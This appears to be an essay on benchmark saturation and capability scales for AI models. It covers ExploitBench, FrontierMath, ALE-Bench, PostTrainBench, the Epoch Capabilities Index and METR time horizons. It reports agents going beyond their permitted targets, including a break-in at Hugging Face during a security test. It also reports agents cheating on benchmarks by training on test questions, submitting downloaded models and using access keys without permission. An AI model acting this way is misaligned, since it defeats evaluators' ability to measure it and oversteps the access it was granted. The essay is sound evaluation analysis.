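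At least one security test reached its ceiling with Astra. According to OpenAI's published scores, reproduced by Willison, Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, up from Sol's 78.5%, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, up from Sol's 30.3%. ExploitBench can't show how far Astra's ability extends beyond the test's hardest task, or whether the next model is more dangerous. ExploitGym can still show both, but it suggests a smaller improvement. If the odds of success had risen by the same factor on ExploitBench as on ExploitGym, Astra would have scored only about 86% on ExploitBench. The tests probably measure somewhat different skills, so ExploitGym can't simply replace ExploitBench.

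A company can replace the test with a real search for unknown flaws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that OpenAI has limited it to approved security customers. This count has no known maximum, because nobody knows how many flaws Firefox contains. Finding such flaws is good evidence that a model can do harm, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the search may have been too short or badly set up. Comparing two models this way would also require giving them the same software, time and budget.

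Harder tests, such as ZeroPath's CatastropheBench, can still show what models are unable to do. But if every model scores zero, as happened on CatastropheBench in July, nobody can tell which one is close to succeeding, so there may be no warning before one does.

Tests of how a model behaves can also reach a ceiling. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards and Astra 0% of the time. That looks like a big improvement, though the sentence that reports it doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without safeguards. Zero is the best possible score, so this test can't show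 whether a later model is safer still. A score of zero also doesn't mean the behaviour never happens. After 100 trials without a violation, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and a company that runs millions of agent tasks would see many violations even at a far lower rate.

False ceilings and weak harnesses are more dangerous in a safety test than in a product comparison. If ARC-AGI-3 tested a dangerous skill and the company's limit were 25%, Sol would have passed as safe on the public games with the official harness, at 13.3%, and failed with better memory settings, at 38.3%. An attacker would use the better settings, so a safety test should give the model the strongest harness available, even though a fair ranking needs the same plain harness for every model. Contamination is less worrying in a safety test because it makes a model look more capable than it is,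 which leads to too much caution. In its second audit, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

More difficult tests take longer to run, too. METR already considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to The Information, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a conference panel that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely, and that evaluating one could eventually take longer than training it. A company testing whether a model could carry out a month-long attack might have to wait a month for each attempt or rely on shorter tests, which the model may already have saturated.

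## Tests that can be scored above human ability

A tester can score some tasks without being able to do them. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. If a model found the primes, anyone could check its answer by multiplying them. Tests made of such tasks can therefore keep measuring progress after models have overtaken every expert.

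Epoch AI recommended this approach, among others, in its May 2026 article on reasoning benchmarks. Older benchmarks were restricted to short, text-only, easily graded tasks that experts can do, and Epoch argues that a new one must drop at least one of these restrictions. Designers can add pictures or make the tasks longer, though longer tasks may not stay difficult for long. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one test of keeping track of very long texts, where earlier models had scored less than 40%. Designers can also accept work that only people can grade, at a cost like that of GDPval's professional graders, or keep the easy grading and set tasks that no expert can do.

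### Unsolved problems with a checking program

Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection that grew to 50 problems in July 2026, pairs each problem with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. A program can check a proposed table in moments by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't find one by trying every possibility, because there are $2^{446{,}224}$ ways to fill the table.

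New models get four attempts at each problem, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Epoch retires a problem once a mathematician has confirmed a solution, because later models may have seen the answer. The collection therefore produces a growing list of solved problems rather than percentage scores.

It isn't always clear who solved these problems. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution to the Hadamard problem and credited three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked it as solved by AI. The day before, Epoch had credited another solution to humans because one of the mathematicians involved thought it practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. Epoch added a "human + AI" label a month later, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*. A checking program can confirm that an answer is correct, but it can't determine how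 much of the answer a model could have found alone.

An unsolved problem may also turn out to be unimportant. The first problem that AI solved in Epoch AI's collection was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it (Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*). Epoch later removed it because it was not notable enough.

Most of these programs can confirm that an object exists but can't confirm that none exists. Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, so even a perfect model might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50. Some programs also accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. A model that quickly factored several enormous numbers would almost certainly have found a new method, but the examples wouldn't prove that the method always works.

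### Proofs that a computer can check

Most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test. A program can still check proofs for many of these problems if they are written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the earlier steps and a few basic axioms, and rejects the proof if any step fails. People can therefore verify a model's proof without trusting the model or following its argument.

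*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark, built with the proof checker Lean, of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, chose 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture, and it gets one attempt at each, with up to \$300 of computing and 72 hours.

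A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), although OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. The pre-release version disproved a conjecture about infinite graphs for \$218 and proved one about the prime factors of sums for \$247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture, from 1931, which Erdős had described as perhaps his first serious problem. Epoch didn't count this one because it cost \$405, which was over budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had let the model run on a cost estimate that proved too low. A 30% price cut would have brought the solution within budget and raised the score to three without any change in the model. A score under a dollar budget therefore depends on price as well as ability, though such a budget makes sense for someone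 deciding what to buy.

The most serious weakness is that Lean can verify a proof of the wrong statement. Someone has to translate each conjecture from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, and small choices can change its meaning. For example, Lean's subtraction for counting numbers gives 3 − 5 = 0, and its division gives 1/0 = 0. A translator who forgets this can make a deep conjecture trivially true or false, and Lean will accept the trivial proof.

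Even a careful translator may have to choose between meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI system worked on an Erdős problem that didn't specify which of several definitions of "density" it meant. The system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and the statement remains open under a third.

Epoch runs submissions through Comparator, a checker that accepts only a proof of exactly the original statement, with the same definitions and no extra assumptions. This stops a model from changing the question but doesn't check whether the original statement expresses it correctly. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain.

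The proof checker Lean can't show whether a result is new or important. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes this point about a set of proofs that OpenAI published in August, and notes that an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had instead found solutions already in the literature, all of which a proof checker would have accepted.

Requiring formal proofs can also make a model look less capable than it is. When an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, on distances between points, its proof in ordinary mathematical prose took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that the 18-page proof could cite. Some of the zeros on the Erdős benchmark may come from models that found the right idea but ran out of budget before they finished writing the proof in Lean.

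### Optimization without a top score

Many useful tasks, such as planning a delivery route or speeding up a program, have better and worse answers rather than just right and wrong ones, and nobody knows the best answer. A benchmark made of such tasks can compare two models that have both beaten the best human solution, but only if its scoring rule preserves the difference between them, which it often doesn't.

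AlgoTune has 154 tasks in which a model rewrites a standard piece of software to make it run faster while still giving correct results. If a model makes task $i$ run $s_i$ times as fast, its score over $n$ tasks is the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_i \frac{1}{s_i}}$$

This prevents one large speed-up from dominating the score, but it also limits how high the score can go. If nobody can speed up a share $u$ of the tasks, the score can never exceed $1/u$, however much faster the others become. With 40% of the tasks stuck at their original speed, the limit is 2.5. This is a realistic concern because *SEDIMA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for better programs, found that many low-level routines stayed near their original speed while other tasks gained much more.

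Speed is also hard to measure precisely. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that on GSO, a similar benchmark, 13 of the 102 reference solutions failed because of random variation in running times. In the paper's AlgoTune tests, each program is timed ten times on each of 100 inputs.

Imajuku, Horie and colleagues built *ALE-Bench* (2025) from 40 problems used in contests on AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. About a thousand people at a time compete in these contests to find the best routes, schedules or plans they can. Imajuku and colleagues argue that the benchmark will remain meaningful after AI overtakes the strongest people, because nobody can compute the best possible solution. The raw scores on each problem support this. In one problem, a program draws a fence around as many mackerel and as few sardines as it can. The best set of runs in *Values Shape What Self-Improving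 Coding Agents Build* (2026) averaged 571,927 points, more than the winning human's score, and another AI system scored even higher.

But the main ALE-Bench score is based on the rank a solution would have achieved among the human contestants, and first is the highest rank. Both AI systems would have come first on the mackerel problem, so they would get the same main score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* keeps even less information, recording only whether AtCoder's checker accepted each solution. As a result, the top models score between 99.5% and 100% on a benchmark designed to have no ceiling.

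Ranks are used because raw points mean different things in different problems. In AtCoder's 2025 final, the human winner scored about 1.81 trillion points and OpenAI's model about 1.65 trillion, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. That gap can't be meaningfully compared with 20,000 points in a problem about fishing.

A single win is also weak evidence of consistency. In December 2025, Sakana AI, which helped to create ALE-Bench, entered an agent in a live four-hour contest. The agent beat 804 people at a cost of about \$1,300, using a method the organisers hadn't expected. The problem was new, so the models couldn't have memorised a solution. Yet the agent's rating over all its contests placed it only 66th among active contestants.

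*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to AI research. It gave AI agents a small language model that had learned only to continue text, and ten hours on one processor to train it to score as well as possible on a target benchmark. The overall score was a weighted average across four small models and seven benchmarks. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions trained by the small models' own developers. More recently, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the small models, for which the developer's version scored 44.8%.

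Agents can beat the developers' scores, and on some targets they already have, but the comparison favors the agents because they train a model for one test, while developers want a model that does many things well. The targets also have maximum scores, so PostTrainBench has plenty of headroom but not an unlimited amount.

Anthropic reports the largest gains of this kind. When asked to speed up code that trains an AI model, its models made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These are the company's own figures, and the size of a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. METR (2026) warns that most optimization benchmarks for AI research have no human baseline, or only one based on 8 or 40 hours of work. An agent may do very well on textbook problems and still fail to improve algorithms that specialists have worked on for years.

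### Games between models

In a game, the opponent sets the difficulty, and the rules decide who has won. This has let people measure the progress of chess engines far above human level for decades. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 is the highest rating any person has reached, while the best engines are rated about 3,600 on engine testers' lists. By the formula that Arena also uses, an engine with that lead would take about 98% of the points against him. The comparison is loose, because engines seldom play people and their ratings come from separate pools of players. Rating differences between engines are more reliable, since the engines play each other constantly.

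Draws bring back the ceiling on chess ratings. From the normal starting position, two top engines draw nearly every serious game. Suppose the stronger one wins one game in 100 and draws the rest. It scores 50.5%, a lead of only 3.5 rating points. If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a perfect engine could do no better than draw against an opponent that never makes a losing mistake, so its rating would stop rising even though it played better.

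Testers therefore begin games from openings that already favour one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping sides, so neither gets an unfair advantage. Suppose the stronger engine wins 60% of its games from the favoured side and the weaker one wins 40% of its own, with all other games drawn. The stronger engine scores 55%, a lead of 35 points. By the standard Lee used for votes, testers would need about 250 games to detect the difference reliably, compared with about 1,040 from the normal position.

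Testers choose openings on the same principle used to choose exam questions in item response theory. If a position is too even, both games end in draws, and if it is too lopsided, each engine wins once. The useful positions lie near the boundary between a draw and a win, and testers have to find new ones as engines improve. The rating gap between two engines also depends on where their games begin, and in this example the same pair can be 3.5 or 35 points apart.

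A single rating can also hide odd weaknesses. Researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. The opponent lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo in most games by leading it into one kind of mistake. KataGo's results against other programs had not revealed this flaw.

Language models are far below the drawing ceiling in chess. In April 2026, the highest rating among 264 listed models was 1,874 (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Epoch is more interested in card games such as Magic: The Gathering, which need little visual skill. It suggests having a model play many games in a row to see whether it improves with practice, as people do. The existing evidence, which Epoch calls patchy, suggests that models don't.

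### Small samples and scores near zero

Very hard tests can hide progress, as easy tests do. Suppose all 68 Erdős problems had a difficulty of 11 on the scale from the earlier Rasch example, and a developer released models with abilities of 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| Ability of the model | Success on one problem | Average number solved | Chance of solving none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.02 | 98% |
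| 5 | 0.25% | 0.17 | 85% |
| 7 | 1.8% | 1.2 | 29% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 8.1 | 0.02% |

If each model improves on the last by the same amount, the benchmark would probably show nothing for the first two, one or two solutions for the third, and then what looks like a sudden breakthrough. Someone watching only this score could wrongly conclude that there had been no progress and then that progress had suddenly sped up. This is less of a problem for optimization tasks, because a model gets credit for any improvement.

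Small counts also make comparisons between models weak. If two equally good models solved two of the 68 problems between them, one model would have solved both about half the time. Repeated attempts give stronger evidence. Epoch found that, across all its runs, Astra solved the graph conjecture in all six attempts and the one about prime factors in all four. The other four models had failed both, but in only one attempt each. With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 in total, which cost over \$220,000, compared with roughly \$20,000 for its benchmark run.

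The set of usable problems also shrinks as models solve them. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Solutions from outside Epoch's fixed-budget runs can't be used to compare models, and they will enter later models' training data. Epoch can exclude solved problems when it tests those later models, but that would already leave only 51.

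### Models that exploit the checker

When no person knows the answer, a model that fools the checking program is harder to catch. HorizonMath, another set of open problems, accepts a formula for an unknown number if its result matches a very precise numerical value. A model could pass by copying the digits into its formula, so HorizonMath uses a second AI model to reject such answers. In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained on the test questions, handed in a finished model they had downloaded, or found access keys and used them without permission. If an AI judge flags a run for cheating, the run gets only the untrained model's score.

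Checking errors distort scores most when real successes are rare. If a model truly solves 2% of a set of problems and exploits a flaw in the checker to pass another 1%, a third of its accepted solutions are false. If it solved 80% and passed another 1% through the same flaw, only about one accepted solution in 80 would be false. Impossible problems add to the risk, because exploiting a flaw is the only way to pass them.

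Better test design can remove some of these opportunities. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which also asks agents to improve training methods, collects the agent's code instead of a trained model. The testers run that code from the beginning and score the model it produces, so an agent can't hand in somebody else's model. Comparator similarly ignores everything the agent did on its own computer and rechecks only the text of the proof. For Open Problems, Epoch waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to its main chart, which is practical while there are only a few solutions to check.

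### Advice, writing and strategy

Success on these tests is strong evidence against contamination, which is one version of the rival explanation. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found, so contamination can't account for Astra's two solutions. The proofs may still combine known techniques in a new way, but mathematicians do much of their own work this way.

Tests that can be scored above human ability are much weaker evidence of progress in the work most people do. Open Problems favours combinatorics and number theory, where a program can often check an answer, and the optimization tests favour software. Since automatic checks also help developers train models, these tests tend to overstate progress elsewhere.

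In PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 trained small models with uneven success. It raised their average score on function calling (giving correctly formed instructions to other software) from 1.5% to 75.9%. On creative writing, it raised the average from 1.3% to only 7.8%, while the developers' versions reached 70.2%. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the difference, because competition mathematics also has exact answers and rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%. The creative-writing scores measure how well Claude could train other models to write, not how well it writes itself.

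Even within mathematics, the tests leave out part of a mathematician's work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not the ability to find them, which is often harder. Advisers also have to find the problem. A business owner who asks how to increase sales may need to hear that her prices are too low, and no checker that starts from her question can give credit for that advice.

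The only available standard for writing is what readers think. Epoch suggests entering AI work in competitions that people already judge, such as short-story contests or best-paper awards. A win would show that a model had matched good human writers. Above that level, the judges' ability would limit what the contests could measure, as it does with GDPval.

Advice and strategy are more promising because people can see whether a plan works without understanding why it is good. But results take time and depend heavily on luck. Suppose a better model's advice raises a new company's chance of surviving three years from 50% to 55%, a valuable gain. To detect that reliably, researchers would have to give each model's advice to about 2,100 companies chosen at random and wait three years. By then, both models would be obsolete.

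## Common scales that join tests of different difficulty

Older models score near zero on tests hard enough for the newest models, which get almost full marks on tests that suited the older ones. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single benchmark can measure progress for long.

Two tests that each measure a limited range of ability can be joined into one wider scale if some models have taken both. GPT-5 mini, for example, scored 78% on a mock version of an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. These scores show that FrontierMath is harder and, with some assumptions, by how much.

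### How one model can link two tests

Suppose model A took only an easy test, model C took only a hard one, and model B took both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

The last column is based on the assumption that scores on both tests follow the Rasch curve, where a model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. If the easy test's difficulty is set to 0, Model A's capability is also 0, because it scored 50%, and B's 88% corresponds to a capability of 2. B scored 27% on the hard test, which puts its capability one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C's 73% on the hard test puts its capability one unit above the difficulty, at 4.

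C is therefore four units ahead of A, although they never took the same test. On this scale, C should score about 98% on the easy test and A about 5% on the hard one, and anyone could check these predictions.

This calculation also assumes that the two curves are equally steep. If the hard test's curve were twice as steep, B would be only half a unit below that test's difficulty and C half a unit above, so C's capability would be 3 instead of 4. The four scores in the table are consistent with either curve. Giving A the hard test as well would help determine which is right, because A would score about 5% with the gentler curve and 0.7% with the steeper one.

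Tests therefore need many models in common to share a reliable scale. *Epoch AI*, an outside summary of that organisation's work, reports that Anthropic adapted Epoch's code to build an internal index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch's public data, and most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own. Too few results connect the two sets of data, so scores on Anthropic's scale aren't directly comparable with scores on Epoch's.

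### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, and a gentle one if they range from easy to very hard. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Release dates and training compute play no part.

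Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models would have linked the tests poorly.

The zero point is arbitrary, as on the Rasch scale. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

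GPT-5's score of 150 is thus set by convention. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has since followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, at 167. The 17-point difference is a real result, and means Astra's lead over GPT-5 was about 85% as large as GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It doesn't mean Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5, because the scale has no true zero.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. The last row below applies the same formula to Astra's index.

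| Model's index | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

Going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but it reaches its ceiling sooner.

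### Whether one number is enough

The formula gives each model a single number for capability, although models have different strengths. It still predicts most scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average $R^2$ was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two developers have focused on different skills. They also acknowledge that their benchmarks probably favour mathematics and reasoning. A model could therefore score higher on the index without giving better legal advice.

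Ho and colleagues also used the scale to test part of the rival explanation. If developers train their models for well-known tests, the models should look more capable on those tests than on others. They took 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later and compared those for which a leading developer had published a score with the rest. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the average rate they found, and this difference could easily be due to chance.

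This is some evidence that training for popular tests doesn't explain most of the rise. But 19 benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and training on material that resembles popular tests could also raise scores on similar tests that developers don't report.

### What happens when every test is saturated

Epoch's launch post calls the index "Saturation-proof". That is fair if it means the index can keep rising after one benchmark saturates, because harder benchmarks can still show progress. But the index can't measure reliably beyond its hardest tests.

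In the worked example, if B had scored 90% on the easy test instead of 88%, the capability estimates for B, and therefore C, would be 0.2 units higher, whereas a score of 99% instead of 98% would raise both by 0.7 units. Near the ceiling, a tiny error in the link between two tests shifts the estimates for all models above it, and a perfect score would fit any sufficiently high capability.

Before fitting the curves, Epoch counts a perfect score as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI, that is the expected score for a model with an index of about 178, so a perfect score would look the same whether the model belonged at 178 or 200. Epoch also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no index, which is better than an index based on almost no information.

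Harder benchmarks solve the problem only if some models already on the scale score above zero on them. When most scores on a new benchmark are near zero, its difficulty is hard to estimate, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it. Later results can then change an older model's position on the scale even though nobody has retested it.

Faulty tests cause a different error, in which a perfect model appears to have limited ability. Bad marking may have capped scores on SWE-bench Verified at 84%, for example. If nobody corrects for such a cap, the formula with a slope of 0.21 would place a model that solved every task about eight points above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it was.

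### Human working time as a scale

METR measures difficulty by how long people take, so its scale doesn't need models to link one task to another. It has skilled people do tasks, records their times, and then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance of success to 80% gives

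$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.69, the odds of success are $h$ to $t$, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would complete 94% of 15-minute tasks, 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

Hours are easier to understand than index points, and the two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found an $R^2$ of 0.85 between a model's capability and the logarithm of its time horizon. Scores on GPQA's hardest questions alone gave 0.75, and the median for individual benchmarks was 0.62. At the index's launch, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

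At that rate, Astra's 17-point lead would give it a time horizon about ten times as long as GPT-5's. Ho and colleagues' formula puts GPT-5's horizon at about three hours, so Astra's would be more than 30 hours. This would be hard to confirm with METR's tasks, because only five of the 228 take people 16 hours or longer.

If those five tasks each took exactly 16 hours and models tried each one once, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete at least four about 19% of the time. A model with a 64-hour horizon and the same $\beta$ would complete fewer than four about 26% of the time, so luck could easily hide a fourfold difference in horizon. Adding longer tasks would help, but someone would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one.

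The estimates became unstable with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower when cheating counts as failure than when it counts as success. METR didn't consider the figures robust. The highest is at least about 24 times the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate as much as 18 months of progress would if horizons double every four months.

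### Choosing tasks near a model's ability

A model can be placed on a long scale without doing every task. In adaptive testing, which some computerised exams use, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, then picks a task whose difficulty is close to that estimate. It stops when the estimate's standard error is small enough.

Suppose a collection of 1,100 tasks follows the Rasch model, with 100 tasks at each whole-number difficulty from 0 to 10. A fixed test uses ten tasks from each level, or 110 in total. For a model with an ability of 7, this test gives a standard error of 0.32, but most of its tasks are too easy or too hard to add much precision. An adaptive test that chose only tasks of difficulty 7 would reach the same precision with 39 tasks. A real adaptive test would need slightly more because it has to find the right level first.

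Adaptive testing no longer saves tasks when the model is beyond the hardest ones, because it can only select from the tasks available. For a model with an ability of 15, even all 1,100 tasks would leave a standard error of about 1, three times as large as the 39 tasks gave for the weaker model.

A common scale needs an estimate of each task's difficulty. Ho and colleagues cite earlier work on adaptive tests for language models, but they used average benchmark scores because results for individual questions often weren't available. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its weight in their scale, even though no model had answered a new question.

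In an adaptive test, each model answers different questions, so an error in the estimated difficulties can favour one model over another. Contamination can do the same, and repeatedly choosing the same few hard tasks makes their answers more likely to leak.

### Making an old test harder by corrupting its text

Writing harder tasks is expensive, so Bradley (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Evaluations*, proposed damaging the text of existing ones. He made 10,000 reading questions, each with a passage and three possible answers, but models could often answer without using the passage. In an early trial, the best model answered about 65% of questions correctly with completely garbled text, compared with 33% for guessing. Bradley therefore kept only the 1,027 questions that both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro got wrong when they couldn't see the passage.

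A program then replaced characters in each passage at random. The garbling rate is the chance of replacing any one character. At a rate of 0.3, a five-letter word stays intact about 17% of the time.

The 12 models Bradley tested were hard to tell apart on clean text. When the text was damaged at a rate of 0.3, their scores largely separated, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview well ahead of the other ten. Phi-3-medium, a small model, matched much larger ones on clean text but fell back among the other small models as the damage increased. Damaging the text therefore allowed the old test to show differences between models again without new questions.

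However, these may not be differences in the same skill. Bradley points out that garbling adds two tasks, reconstructing the text and answering from incomplete information. At a garbling rate of 0.4, o3-mini ranked below both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3-mini is about half a unit above GPT-4o, or nearly a year of progress. They used its high reasoning setting and Bradley used the medium one, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the disagreement also suggests that the garbled test rewards the ability to repair damaged text, which few users need. Comparing its rankings with those from a harder reading test on clean text would show how much this ability affects them.

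Bradley selected questions that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had got wrong without the passage, so those two models did unusually badly once the passage became almost unreadable. At a garbling rate of 0.6, 10 of the 12 models scored well below the 33% expected from guessing. Heavy garbling can also destroy the information needed to answer, which creates a false ceiling that no model can exceed by reading better. Bradley found rates between 0.3 and 0.4 the most informative.

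### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI also treats a steeper trend as faster progress. The main objection is that the index has no natural unit, and the distances between scores depend on the choice of fitted curve.

In the worked example, model B was two units ahead of A, and C was two units ahead of B, so progress looked steady. If we replace the S-shaped curve with a straight line, each percentage point on either test represents the same amount of capability. B is 38 points ahead of A on the easy test, and C is 46 points ahead of B on the hard one. The second step is now 21% larger than the first, so progress seems to have sped up, even though the scores haven't changed.

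Real scores don't clearly favour either curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.868 compared with 0.864. The choice of curve probably matters less with dozens of overlapping tests than with two, but it could still affect small changes in the estimated speed of progress.

The choice of benchmarks may matter more. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. But 22 of the 39 benchmarks they list came out in April 2024 or later, and many of those test programming, mathematics or other multi-step work. Models that reason before answering are especially good at such tasks. Adding these tests may have made progress look faster by giving more weight to what newer models do best.

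The method also tends to find accelerations that aren't there. In simulated data with a constant rate of progress, it found one 38% of the time on average. METR's horizons also started growing faster in 2024, which is some evidence that the acceleration is real. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they could share the same bias.

Human time is a natural unit for the length of a task, but not necessarily for ability. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6 at about twelve. The gain of about seven hours is larger than all earlier progress combined, but it amounts to about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and Opus 4.5. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time people need, steady growth in ability will produce an exponential rise in the time horizon.

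Some conclusions don't depend on these choices. Stretching one part of a scale, compressing another, and adjusting the difficulties and curves to match leaves every predicted score and the order of the models unchanged. Delays measured in months don't change either. If one company reaches a certain level in March and another reaches it in July, the second is four months behind on any scale that keeps the models in the same order.

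Forecasts that extend a straight line depend on the choice of scale. Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks. On a scale that stretched out the higher values, the same history would curve upwards, and extending the curve could give a different answer. A prediction that a model with an index of 167 will score about 85% on WeirdML is safer, because anyone can run the test.
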